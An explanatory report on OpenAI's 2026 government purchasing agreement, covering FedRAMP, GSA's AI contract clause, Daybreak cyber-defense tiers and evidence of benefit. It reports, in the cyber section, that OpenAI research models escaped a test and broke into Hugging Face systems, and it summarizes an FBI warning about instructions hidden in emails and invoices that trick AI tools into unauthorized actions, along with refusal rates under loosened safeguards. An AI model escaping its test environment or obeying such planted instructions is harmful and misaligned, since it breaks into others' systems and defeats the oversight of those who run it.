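Several states were customers before October, under their own arrangements. MassInsider's *Massachusetts Launches Enterprise AI Assistant Across State Government* (2026) describes a contract with OpenAI to provide a ChatGPT-based assistant to nearly 40,000 state workers. The Oregon Health Authority issued a solicitation for 150 ChatGPT Enterprise licenses. To buy on the 2026 terms, it would have to request prices for an estimated amount of usage instead. OpenAI's examples from Georgia, Minnesota and North Carolina show that public employees there use ChatGPT, but not that their governments have moved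 to the new terms.

The lack of announcements is weak evidence about demand. Most states begin their budget year in July, so they had set their 2026–27 budgets before OpenAI made the offer, and a state that needs its own contract has to negotiate one first. Bot Mutiny found a reporting requirement among the OneGov terms, so better figures should exist eventually, but GSA has not said whether it will publish them.

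## Data protection and contract terms

An employee who pastes a benefits application into ChatGPT sends it to a service that OpenAI runs outside the agency. OpenAI promises not to train its models on such data, and one version of ChatGPT has federal security authorization. GSA's contract terms can add stricter duties, but GSA has not published which version of its AI terms applies to the 2026 agreement.

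### OpenAI's commitment not to train on the data

Language models can sometimes repeat passages from the text they were trained on. If OpenAI trained a model on a government's conversations, the model might later reveal part of a confidential file to someone else. By default, OpenAI does not train on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers enter or on the answers they receive. It gave federal employees the same assurance under the 2025 offer, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* extends the commitment to the FedRAMP version.

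OpenAI still stores the conversations. The customer's workspace retention policy determines for how long, and FedRAMP sets no general 30-day limit. An agency therefore has to choose a period that satisfies both its privacy rules and the laws on keeping government records.

The commitment covers only training, so by itself it would not stop a supplier from letting staff read conversations or from studying them to decide what to sell. GSA drafted its AI clause to restrict both.

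### What FedRAMP checks

FedRAMP sorts cloud services into Low, Moderate and High levels, according to how much harm a security failure could do. Moderate is for data whose loss or exposure could cause serious harm, but not severe or catastrophic harm. FedRAMP does not cover classified information.

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI announced FedRAMP Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and the API in *OpenAI available at FedRAMP Moderate* (2026). The authorization came through FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that GSA introduced in March 2025. It requires a supplier to show, partly through automated checks, that it meets Key Security Indicators, and to keep the government informed about how it runs the service. FedRAMP had already put ChatGPT Enterprise on a priority track for AI services, noting that the product came with guarantees of data separation and protection.

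These are checks on the security of the service. They don't establish whether ChatGPT's answers are accurate or whether it treats applicants fairly.

Each agency must still decide whether to authorize ChatGPT on its systems, but it can use the FedRAMP evidence instead of starting from scratch. GSA also advises agencies to build on approvals that other agencies have granted. GSA requires cloud suppliers to have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it. The second option may explain how agencies could take up the $1 offer in August 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced the Moderate authorization.

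Carahsoft advertised the 2025 product as storing data only in the United States. GSA does not mention where data is stored in its release on the 2026 agreement, so an agency that needs US-only storage should get that commitment in writing.

### What the authorized version lacks

The FedRAMP version runs somewhat behind the commercial one. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed these main differences:

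- In a web browser, staff can use only Chat. Work and Codex require specially configured desktop software.
- Web search is "offline", meaning that ChatGPT searches pages OpenAI has already stored. Results may be out of date.
- The API includes all of OpenAI's flagship GPT models and its Daybreak models, but no specialized models for images, speech, transcription, live conversation or life science.
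- iPhone users have to sign in through a browser.

The browser restriction may affect quality and cost. On OpenAI's rate card, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the table above, are available in Work and Codex but not in Chat. If the same limits apply in the FedRAMP version, an agency that allows only browser access gets neither model.

With offline search, an employee checking whether a regulation changed this week would need to find the current text separately and upload it. OpenAI advises doing the same for any task where current information is essential.

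OpenAI also warns that announcements about its commercial products don't necessarily apply to the FedRAMP version. But the gap between the two seems to be narrowing. In April, OpenAI promised access to Codex "soon", and by November it was available.

An agency that already uses the commercial version can ask OpenAI about a one-time move. Conversations can transfer, but attached files do not. Links to those files may still appear but won't open, so staff need to save copies before the move.

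### What a state or city gets

Federal agencies have to consider FedRAMP, but a state or city can generally choose the ordinary commercial version. Both versions exclude customer data from training by default and offer the same retention options. The commercial version gets new features sooner and includes some that the FedRAMP version lacks.

OpenAI applies tighter access restrictions and feature controls to the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT than to the standard version. GSA's description of the discount suggests that states and cities can buy the FedRAMP version at half price too. The 10% surcharge is small for a city that handles sensitive records, but police and health data come under separate rules, and FedRAMP authorization does not by itself show compliance with them.

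A government's data protections may depend more on its contract than on which version of ChatGPT it uses. GSA's March 2026 draft of its AI clause defined "Government" as any body eligible to buy through GSA, which would include states and cities using cooperative purchasing. A state that writes its own contract, as California seems to have done, has to negotiate equivalent protections itself.

### How GSA's AI clause developed

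GSA circulated one draft of the AI clause in January 2026 and another in March, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). GSA had planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule quickly, but delayed it and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA released a revised draft on June 17 and held a public listening session on July 14.

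GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation from its own regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

The clause changed considerably between March and September:

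| | March 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor provides or uses for the contract | Language-model products the government buys, if they handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Foreign-control rules, which contractors need not pass down to fully open models |
| Political content | "Commercial efforts" to keep the AI neutral and nonpartisan | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
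| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

### Who may use government data, and for what

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government ownership of everything its staff put into an AI system and everything the system produced for them. A supplier could use this data only to perform the contract, provide support, or do something else the contracting officer had approved in writing. It could not train models on the data or use it for advertising, sales or other business decisions.

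The draft also required "eyes off" handling, meaning supplier staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary. The supplier had to record each case in a log the government could see, keep the data separate from other customers' data, and delete it when the contract ended. The June revision kept both government ownership and the ban on training, according to PubKGroup.

In the final clause, GSA added a definition of "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works. For example, if a regulator's staff suddenly asked ChatGPT hundreds of questions about one bank, the pattern could reveal an investigation even if no single question did. The definition covers what can be inferred from records taken together. It resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at the July session.

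The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If the clause applies to an agency's order, OpenAI can't reduce the agency's rights under it by changing OpenAI's standard terms.

An agency that buys through a reseller contracts with the reseller, but OpenAI handles the data. The final clause requires the contractor to pass the duties down to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" when vetting AI subcontractors. A reseller therefore takes on some risk for a service it does not run, which may affect the price it quotes.

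### What suppliers must disclose

Under the March draft, a contractor had 30 days after award to list every AI system it used for the contract. It also had to disclose whether anyone had modified a system to comply with certain outside rules, probably including the European Union's AI Act. The AI had to summarize its intermediate steps, explain which model handled a request and why, and link to the sources it used.

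The final clause also requires contractors to report a material change within seven calendar days if it increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

The seven-day duty could be useful with ChatGPT, because OpenAI replaces its models often and a prompt that works well on one may work badly on the next. But the supplier will usually be the first to judge whether a change is serious enough to report. The March draft had a more practical safeguard. It would have required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to keep an old model available alongside its replacement for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. Agencies could have used that time to run their own tests on both.

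The March draft would also have barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". OpenAI's usage rules are largely such policies, as are the identity checks it requires for its cyber tools. Read literally, the draft could have let an agency demand answers that OpenAI withholds from other customers. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed a narrower license for the government in the June revision (PSC, 2026). An agency should check whether its contract includes the ban on refusals, because the ban changes what staff can expect ChatGPT to do.

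### The "unbiased AI" requirement

A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March draft made this a contract duty by requiring suppliers to make commercial efforts to keep their AI truthful and nonpartisan. The draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma that the AI must not favor. If an agency terminated a contract because the supplier failed to comply, the supplier would have to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system.

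Suppliers would have found it hard to prove compliance, because people disagree about which answers are neutral and a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Tillipman called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

The final clause drops the list of principles and the ban on building in partisan judgments. Suppliers must make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The government can still request documents on how a supplier tests for the principles and run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that phrase could mean very different things to different people.

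Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, said the final wording leaves less room for political pressure but still leaves some. That seems right, because an official who dislikes ChatGPT's answers on a political subject would have trouble proving a breach of the "reasonable efforts" standard but could suspend its use without proving one. OpenAI would then lose revenue immediately, because the agreement has no minimum spend.

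### What the companies objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June revision. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were particularly worried about models that one company publishes and another runs.

Nvidia argued that the clause would exclude open models from government work because their publishers could not meet the duties it would pass down to them. A company that releases an open model may never learn that a government contractor is using it, and never receives government data. Nvidia also cited a July letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. More than 230 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir.

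Palantir, whose platform lets customers use other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency has no independent authority to make one for the whole government and that the terms conflict with normal commercial practice. The second argument has some force because GSA has said that OneGov should adopt commercial terms wherever possible.

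The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said contractors that only use or resell a model cannot guarantee its neutrality, stop its developer from reviewing content, or force the developer to disclose intermediate steps.

GSA accepted much of the argument about control. Duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's proposal that obligations "should follow the data". Contractors also don't have to pass the foreign-control rules down to fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the parameters. That exception doesn't cover open-weight models, even though they were the subject of the July letter.

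Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause, but GSA kept it, and contractors are still responsible for implementing it when they use other companies' models. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had revised the clause to reduce duplicate compliance work and clarify contractors' obligations. The spokesperson did not address Palantir's argument about legal authority, which the company can raise again in the formal rulemaking.

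The dispute over open models matters little for ChatGPT bought from OpenAI, because OpenAI both develops and runs the product. It matters more to an agency using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft is in the position Palantir described.

### Which version binds the 2026 agreement

GSA's release of September 10 says only that the agreement incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions". It gives no date or clause number for those terms, and GSA had not yet issued the final clause. The public documents don't show whether the agreement contains the June draft, wording that GSA negotiated with OpenAI, or a promise to follow whatever GSA adopted later.

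The terms may also vary from order to order. According to Wiley, GSA planned to add the final clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in a November 6 update. Once the clause is in a seller's schedule contract, new orders under that contract should include it. Contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. A federal agency that ordered on October 1 could therefore have different terms from one that orders in December, at the same price. An agency buying directly from OpenAI or through a cloud marketplace can't assume that the schedule's terms apply.

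If an agency terminates a $1 million order for cause, the final clause limits OpenAI's or the reseller's liability for decommissioning costs to $250,000, whereas the March draft had no limit. Before placing an order, a buyer should ask for the full text of the AI terms and check which document takes precedence if they conflict with OpenAI's own terms.

### Pricing protection, usage reports and the one-year checkpoint

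Bot Mutiny's summary of GSA's OneGov page is the source for the most-favored pricing, OpenAI's reports to GSA on usage and savings, and the one-year checkpoint. The exact wording of these terms is not public. GSA does not mention them in its release or on its buying page, which it updated on November 25.

A most-favored pricing term normally requires a supplier to match the best price it gives comparable customers. Suppose OpenAI gave a bank 60% off GPT-6.2 Sol. The bank would pay 80 cents per million input tokens while governments paid $1, and GSA could ask OpenAI to match the lower price. Whether that worked would depend largely on who counts as comparable and whether GSA can find out what other customers pay. If OpenAI raised its list price for everyone, the term would probably not protect governments, because no other customer would be paying less.

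The usage data would let GSA see how much agencies use ChatGPT and what they pay, which could help it negotiate the next agreement. The data could also improve GSA's savings claims. GSA credits OneGov with about $1.68 billion in savings, including $1.4 billion from AI deals, but has not explained how it calculated either figure. Savings data from OpenAI would need the same scrutiny, because the company has an obvious interest in comparing its prices with the normal commercial bill rather than with the $1 deal. In the earlier example, for a user with $20 of usage a month, an agency pays $25 less than the normal commercial bill but about $10 more than under the $1 deal.

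If GSA counts from the start of the agreement, the checkpoint would fall around October 2027, with 15 months left. GSA could use it to compare actual usage and savings with what it expected, and to press OpenAI for changes. Bot Mutiny describes the checkpoint's purpose only as assessing progress, so there is no public evidence that GSA could end the agreement or reset the price at that point. An individual agency can stop using ChatGPT without waiting for the checkpoint.

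### The White House memos on using and buying AI

GSA says the agreement supports two memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI in certain high-impact ways, such as helping to decide who receives a benefit. An agency that buys ChatGPT through GSA must still complete an assessment for each such use, and may need information that only OpenAI has. GSA's March draft required contractors to supply this information on request.

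M-25-22 encourages agencies to buy AI developed and produced in the United States. The March draft turned that preference into a ban on foreign systems and components, but GSA later softened it. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes the draft as the latest step in a multi-year effort to steer agencies toward American AI.

Both memos instruct federal agencies, so they bind OpenAI only where a contract requires it to follow them. They do not apply to states, cities or tribes, which must use their own rules to decide when an employee may use ChatGPT on a resident's case.

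## What the cyber defense access allows

A city security officer might ask ChatGPT whether a flaw in the city's payment website could let an intruder in, and an intruder might ask much the same question. OpenAI screens cybersecurity requests to prevent misuse, but the screening can also block legitimate defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Under Daybreak, OpenAI checks who its users are and what they plan to do, then relaxes some of the restrictions.

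Filters around the model block some requests, and OpenAI has trained the model itself to refuse others. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red also includes cyber models that OpenAI has trained to accept more sensitive work.

### What each tier covers

Any ChatGPT customer can already use the general models to review code for security flaws, write patches and work out how someone might attack a system. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue, for tasks such as investigating break-ins, analyzing malicious software, ranking vulnerabilities by urgency and checking that patches work. Red is for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and for proving that a flaw can be exploited.

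In late November 2026, OpenAI listed these rules for its main models:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organizations |
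| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

OpenAI's September announcement advertised GPT-6 Astra as one of the tools public servants should have. Blue users can use Astra, but it refuses their requests as often as anyone else's. OpenAI says it is working to extend the relaxed safeguards to Astra in Blue but gives no date.

A team with Blue therefore has to choose between a newer model with normal refusals and an older one that refuses less. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also has twice the input price of the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, so a government with the 50% discount pays as much for input to the older model as a business pays for input to the newer one.

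Users can still have some requests refused in either tier, even Red. OpenAI wrote in August that Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the filters, but it now tells users that most existing safeguards still apply.

### How a government gets approved

An organization applies through OpenAI's website. OpenAI may ask for evidence of its identity and details of its security capabilities, planned defensive work and ChatGPT workspace. Red requires a separate application and stronger verification. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device that proves who is signing in.

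OpenAI has promised to approve every verified government entity for Blue, an assurance other applicants don't have. It warns that buying ChatGPT under the 2026 agreement does not by itself guarantee access. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page defines "verified". A state department should have little trouble proving that it is a government entity, but a small water district with a commercial email address may find this harder.

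Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it and chooses which employees may use it. API projects need their own approval and settings. In Codex, the user must also switch Daybreak on; otherwise, they get the standard refusals.

Users may work only on systems that their organization owns or operates, or that it has explicit permission to test. Local governments often rely on software that a supplier runs. If a supplier runs a county's online tax portal, for example, the county would need the supplier's permission to test it. A state security office could test a county's systems if the county agreed, but could not share its Daybreak access with the county's employees.

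OpenAI lists monitoring, legal attestations and restrictions on approved uses among its controls. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that the company will monitor and supervise Red users closely. OpenAI did not explain in August what its monitoring covers, which matters because an agency's requests may describe weaknesses the agency has not yet fixed. Approval also does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI would not store the requests. An agency should settle both points before uploading logs from a break-in.

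### What governments pay

The half-price offer for Blue comes with training for leaders and security staff. Blue runs on general models, which governments already get at half price, so the offer may just be the ordinary usage discount. OpenAI's announcement gives no separate price for Blue.

Red has no discount, and the bill may also rise because GPT-5.6 Cyber tends to use more reasoning tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol.

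### The $1 billion for frontline defenders

Some governments may be able to get Daybreak for less than half price. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the $1 billion that the company committed on September 3, 2026 is meant for security teams with small budgets and covers access, training, support and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the money more narrowly, as credit for OpenAI's own products. The commitment therefore probably costs OpenAI well under $1 billion, and a city can't use the credit to hire a security analyst.

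OpenAI is starting in the United States, giving priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that essential services have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defenses. OpenAI does not name federal agencies among the recipients, so those agencies probably have only the half-price offer.

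OpenAI wants recipients to use up the $1 billion within six months, by about early March 2027, so a city that starts on subsidized access in January might have to start paying within a couple of months. The half-price offer lasts until the end of 2028.

A city appears to be eligible for both programs, but OpenAI does not say whether customers can combine them. If they can, $10,000 of credit would buy usage with a list price of $20,000, compared with $10,000 if OpenAI deducts credit at the full price. The subsidy could matter most for Red. The September 10 offer does not discount Red, but OpenAI says the $1 billion covers its "cyber models" as well as its other Daybreak products.

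The program also includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat intelligence and helps with incidents at thousands of public bodies. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water system defenders Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in free API credits, Daybreak access and technical help to states and utilities affected by attacks on water systems. OpenAI says the teams found and fixed problems while the water systems kept running.

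### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's main evidence for Daybreak is its own test of how often its models complete sensitive security requests, such as ones about getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue.

These results support Red much more than Blue. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol still declined nearly all of them. The test consists of the kind of work OpenAI reserves for Red, so the 2.0% does not mean that Blue fails at everyday defense. But OpenAI published no equivalent figure for everyday defensive requests, the work it offers governments at half price.

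The test also measures how often the model complies with requests, not how well it can carry them out. CyberScoop reported that Sol "succeeded" in 1.5% of the requests, which could give the impression that the model tried the rest and failed. OpenAI ran the test internally and did not say how many requests it used.

In tests of skill, GPT-5.6 Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at judging the severity of newly found flaws and at one test of whether a known flaw is exploitable. It did worse at an open-ended search for vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. On a harder exploitation test, Sol with Blue did best in the standard setting, which limits an agent to 300 steps. Blue is cheaper, and it may also be the better choice for a team that mainly wants to find flaws and explain them to whoever has to fix them.

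OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Cyber to look for flaws in real software. The model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An attacker could combine them to get past one of V8's protections. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI says the model has also found three critical flaws in a popular database and more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, the core program that controls a computer. In August, OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and fix those.

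Google accepted the report of the V8 flaws and acted on it, which is strong evidence that the model can find serious problems in well-tested software. But OpenAI's specialists directed the work and checked the results, so a county may not do as well. Experts told CyberScoop that AI systems still need substantial human guidance to find and exploit flaws. Some research has also found that, without guidance, even models close to the best can leave a flaw partly open or introduce a new bug while fixing it.

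Like OpenAI, Anthropic reports rapid progress at finding flaws. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic benchmark on which language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

### Whether defenders have a head start

OpenAI presents Daybreak as urgent because it thinks defenders have a temporary lead. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the company at first gave its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that open-weight models with similar abilities are now "only a few months behind". Attackers can download those models too. He therefore argues that defenders should use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers can use it to find them.

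Brockman wrote the essay after OpenAI research models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In late August OpenAI followed the essay with an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asks governments to fund cyber defense and expand trusted access programs. OpenAI counts 156 signatories, including some that sell the services the letter recommends. One signatory, the security firm SpecterOps, is also a Daybreak partner. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, Frank (2026) explains that the firm agreed with the letter's principles, including that the weaknesses already exist.

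OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the argument, and it has judged these risks poorly in the past. Brockman admits the company underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* adds that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing that risk.

Still, the forecast of more AI-assisted attacks within months was right, although the evidence was unclear at first. Martin (2026) reported on September 22 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026,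 *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

By November 24, the UK's NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On December 5, the FBI reported that attackers had used AI to automate much of their work, from scouting targets to stealing data, in campaigns since at least October against targets that included government and law enforcement (FBI, 2026, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on state and local governments (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

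The claim that governments get a head start looks weaker, because attackers were already using AI when the GSA agreement took effect on October 1. Even a government that signed up that day had no chance to prepare first.

The NCSC says attackers are combining ready-made hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and exploiting old weaknesses. OpenAI may still be right that defenders have access to better models, but restricting the most capable models gives little protection to a city with an old, unpatched server, because attackers can find it with a much weaker model.

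Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, also argues that AI favors attackers for now. Defenders can't yet use it as freely because autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on. An attacker's AI agent can fail repeatedly and try again, while a mistake by a county's agent could shut down its emergency dispatch system.

Attackers' tools may also improve soon. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' news article about the post, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

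The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that current attacks are noisy enough to detect easily. Blue can help a team carry out that practice, but many of the basic steps require no special access to AI.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), which calls finding vulnerabilities "only the beginning".

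The best public figures on this gap come from Project Glasswing, a program in which Anthropic gives security researchers its models to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source software. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, went through the version of November 2, 2026, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the count:

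| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total listed | 7,349 |

By this count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had about 30,000 more findings that it had not listed. Between early September and early November, the total grew by nearly 12,000 and the number marked fixed grew by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

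The real share of flaws fixed is probably higher. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 disclosed, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to its report, while VulnCheck counted only those with the status "fixed". The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some reason to criticize a rival source, but even by Anthropic's figures, about seven in eight disclosed flaws remain unpatched.

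Checking the findings takes at least as much effort as fixing them. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl published, the project found 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. It had not yet assessed the other nine.

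Most unfixed flaws may never cause harm, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two. According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), in November Anthropic cut the period before it publicly discloses a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. That leaves less time to fix flaws before attackers can read the details.

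Governments mostly install fixes written by others, such as open-source maintainers, but they still have more work to do when AI finds more flaws. The Record reported that an NCSC official has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install across all their systems. Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone.

A government has to do both for software it wrote itself, such as an old state tax system. Blue could help staff find a flaw, draft a patch and test it. Someone who understands the system still has to decide whether the patch is safe to install before tax season.

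### What a town without security staff can do

A town whose only IT worker is a part-time contractor may get more from ordinary ChatGPT than from Daybreak. Brockman asked ChatGPT Work, running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including email settings that let others forge messages from him, an insecure web component and an unencrypted connection. It then spent an hour fixing them. A town's website could easily have the same problems, and attackers are now looking for old weaknesses of this kind.

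Brockman's site was simple, though, and he could tolerate mistakes. An AI agent that changes a town's email settings incorrectly could stop residents from receiving official notices. Brockman advises organizations to be more cautious than he was, by starting with a scan that can read systems but not change them and having a person make every decision.

If the town connects ChatGPT to its inbox, it takes on another risk. The FBI warns that attackers hide instructions in emails and invoices to trick AI tools into unauthorized actions. It recommends requiring a person's approval before any tool that reads outside material makes payments or alters records.

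A town can also hire a security company that uses Daybreak on its behalf. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. The partner keeps access to the models, works within limits agreed with the customer, and can help find and fix flaws. This suits a town better than running Blue itself, but the partner sets its own price, and the half-price discount probably does not apply because it covers only OpenAI's "first-party" usage. The MS-ISAC pilot may be a better fit for towns that can join, since it includes hands-on help.

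The contractor's time is likely to cost more than the AI. At half price, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $2 for every million tokens of code or logs it reads, so an agent that rereads the material will cost more. If a scan produced 34 reports like curl's and each took two hours to check, the contractor would spend 68 hours and might find only a few minor flaws. A town with a small security budget should probably spend those hours first on the FBI's basic recommendations, such as listing every internet-facing system, taking unnecessary ones offline and restricting access to administrators' login pages.

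## What the evidence of benefit shows

OpenAI promoted the 2026 agreement with examples of what public employees had already done with its products. In its September announcement, it cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Georgia's Department of Revenue, North Carolina's state treasurer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the cyber defenders who use Daybreak. It has also used a translation office in Minnesota as an example.

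These examples are good evidence that ChatGPT speeds up some government work, but weaker evidence of how much time it saves, because most compare a quick first draft with finished work or rely on people's own estimates. GSA's claim that its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion is doubtful, because it probably counts discounts on software that agencies would not have bought at full price.

### Literature reviews at the CDC

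According to OpenAI, the CDC produced most initial reports for literature reviews in under 30 minutes, while such reviews used to take days or months. OpenAI also says that 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains, but it does not give the number of experts, so this could mean 11 people out of 12.

The CDC is more modest in its advice to state and local health agencies. Its *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* draws on a 2025 "internal exploratory evaluation" of Deep Research tools and gives neither of OpenAI's figures. The CDC found the tools well suited to tasks such as summarizing research on a new health threat or comparing laws across states. It advises against using them when an agency needs a comprehensive literature review, when the sources are behind paywalls, or when there is no time for an expert to check the result.

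OpenAI is therefore comparing the time to a first draft with the time to a finished review. A fairer test would count all the hours until the review is ready to use. The UK government ran one, which it describes in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*. It recorded the hours for two literature reviews, one with AI tools and one without:

| Phase | Without AI (hours) | With AI (hours) | Difference with AI |
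|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 23 | 16 | 7 fewer |
| Selection | 10 | 14 | 4 more |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 | 19 fewer |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | 14 fewer |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | 8.75 more |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | 27.25 fewer |

The review with AI took 23% fewer hours than the one without. It had taken 36 fewer hours before revisions began, but its revisions took almost nine hours longer. The overall saving is useful but far smaller than a cut from days to 30 minutes. Because there was only one review of each kind, some of the difference may come from the reviewers rather than the tools.

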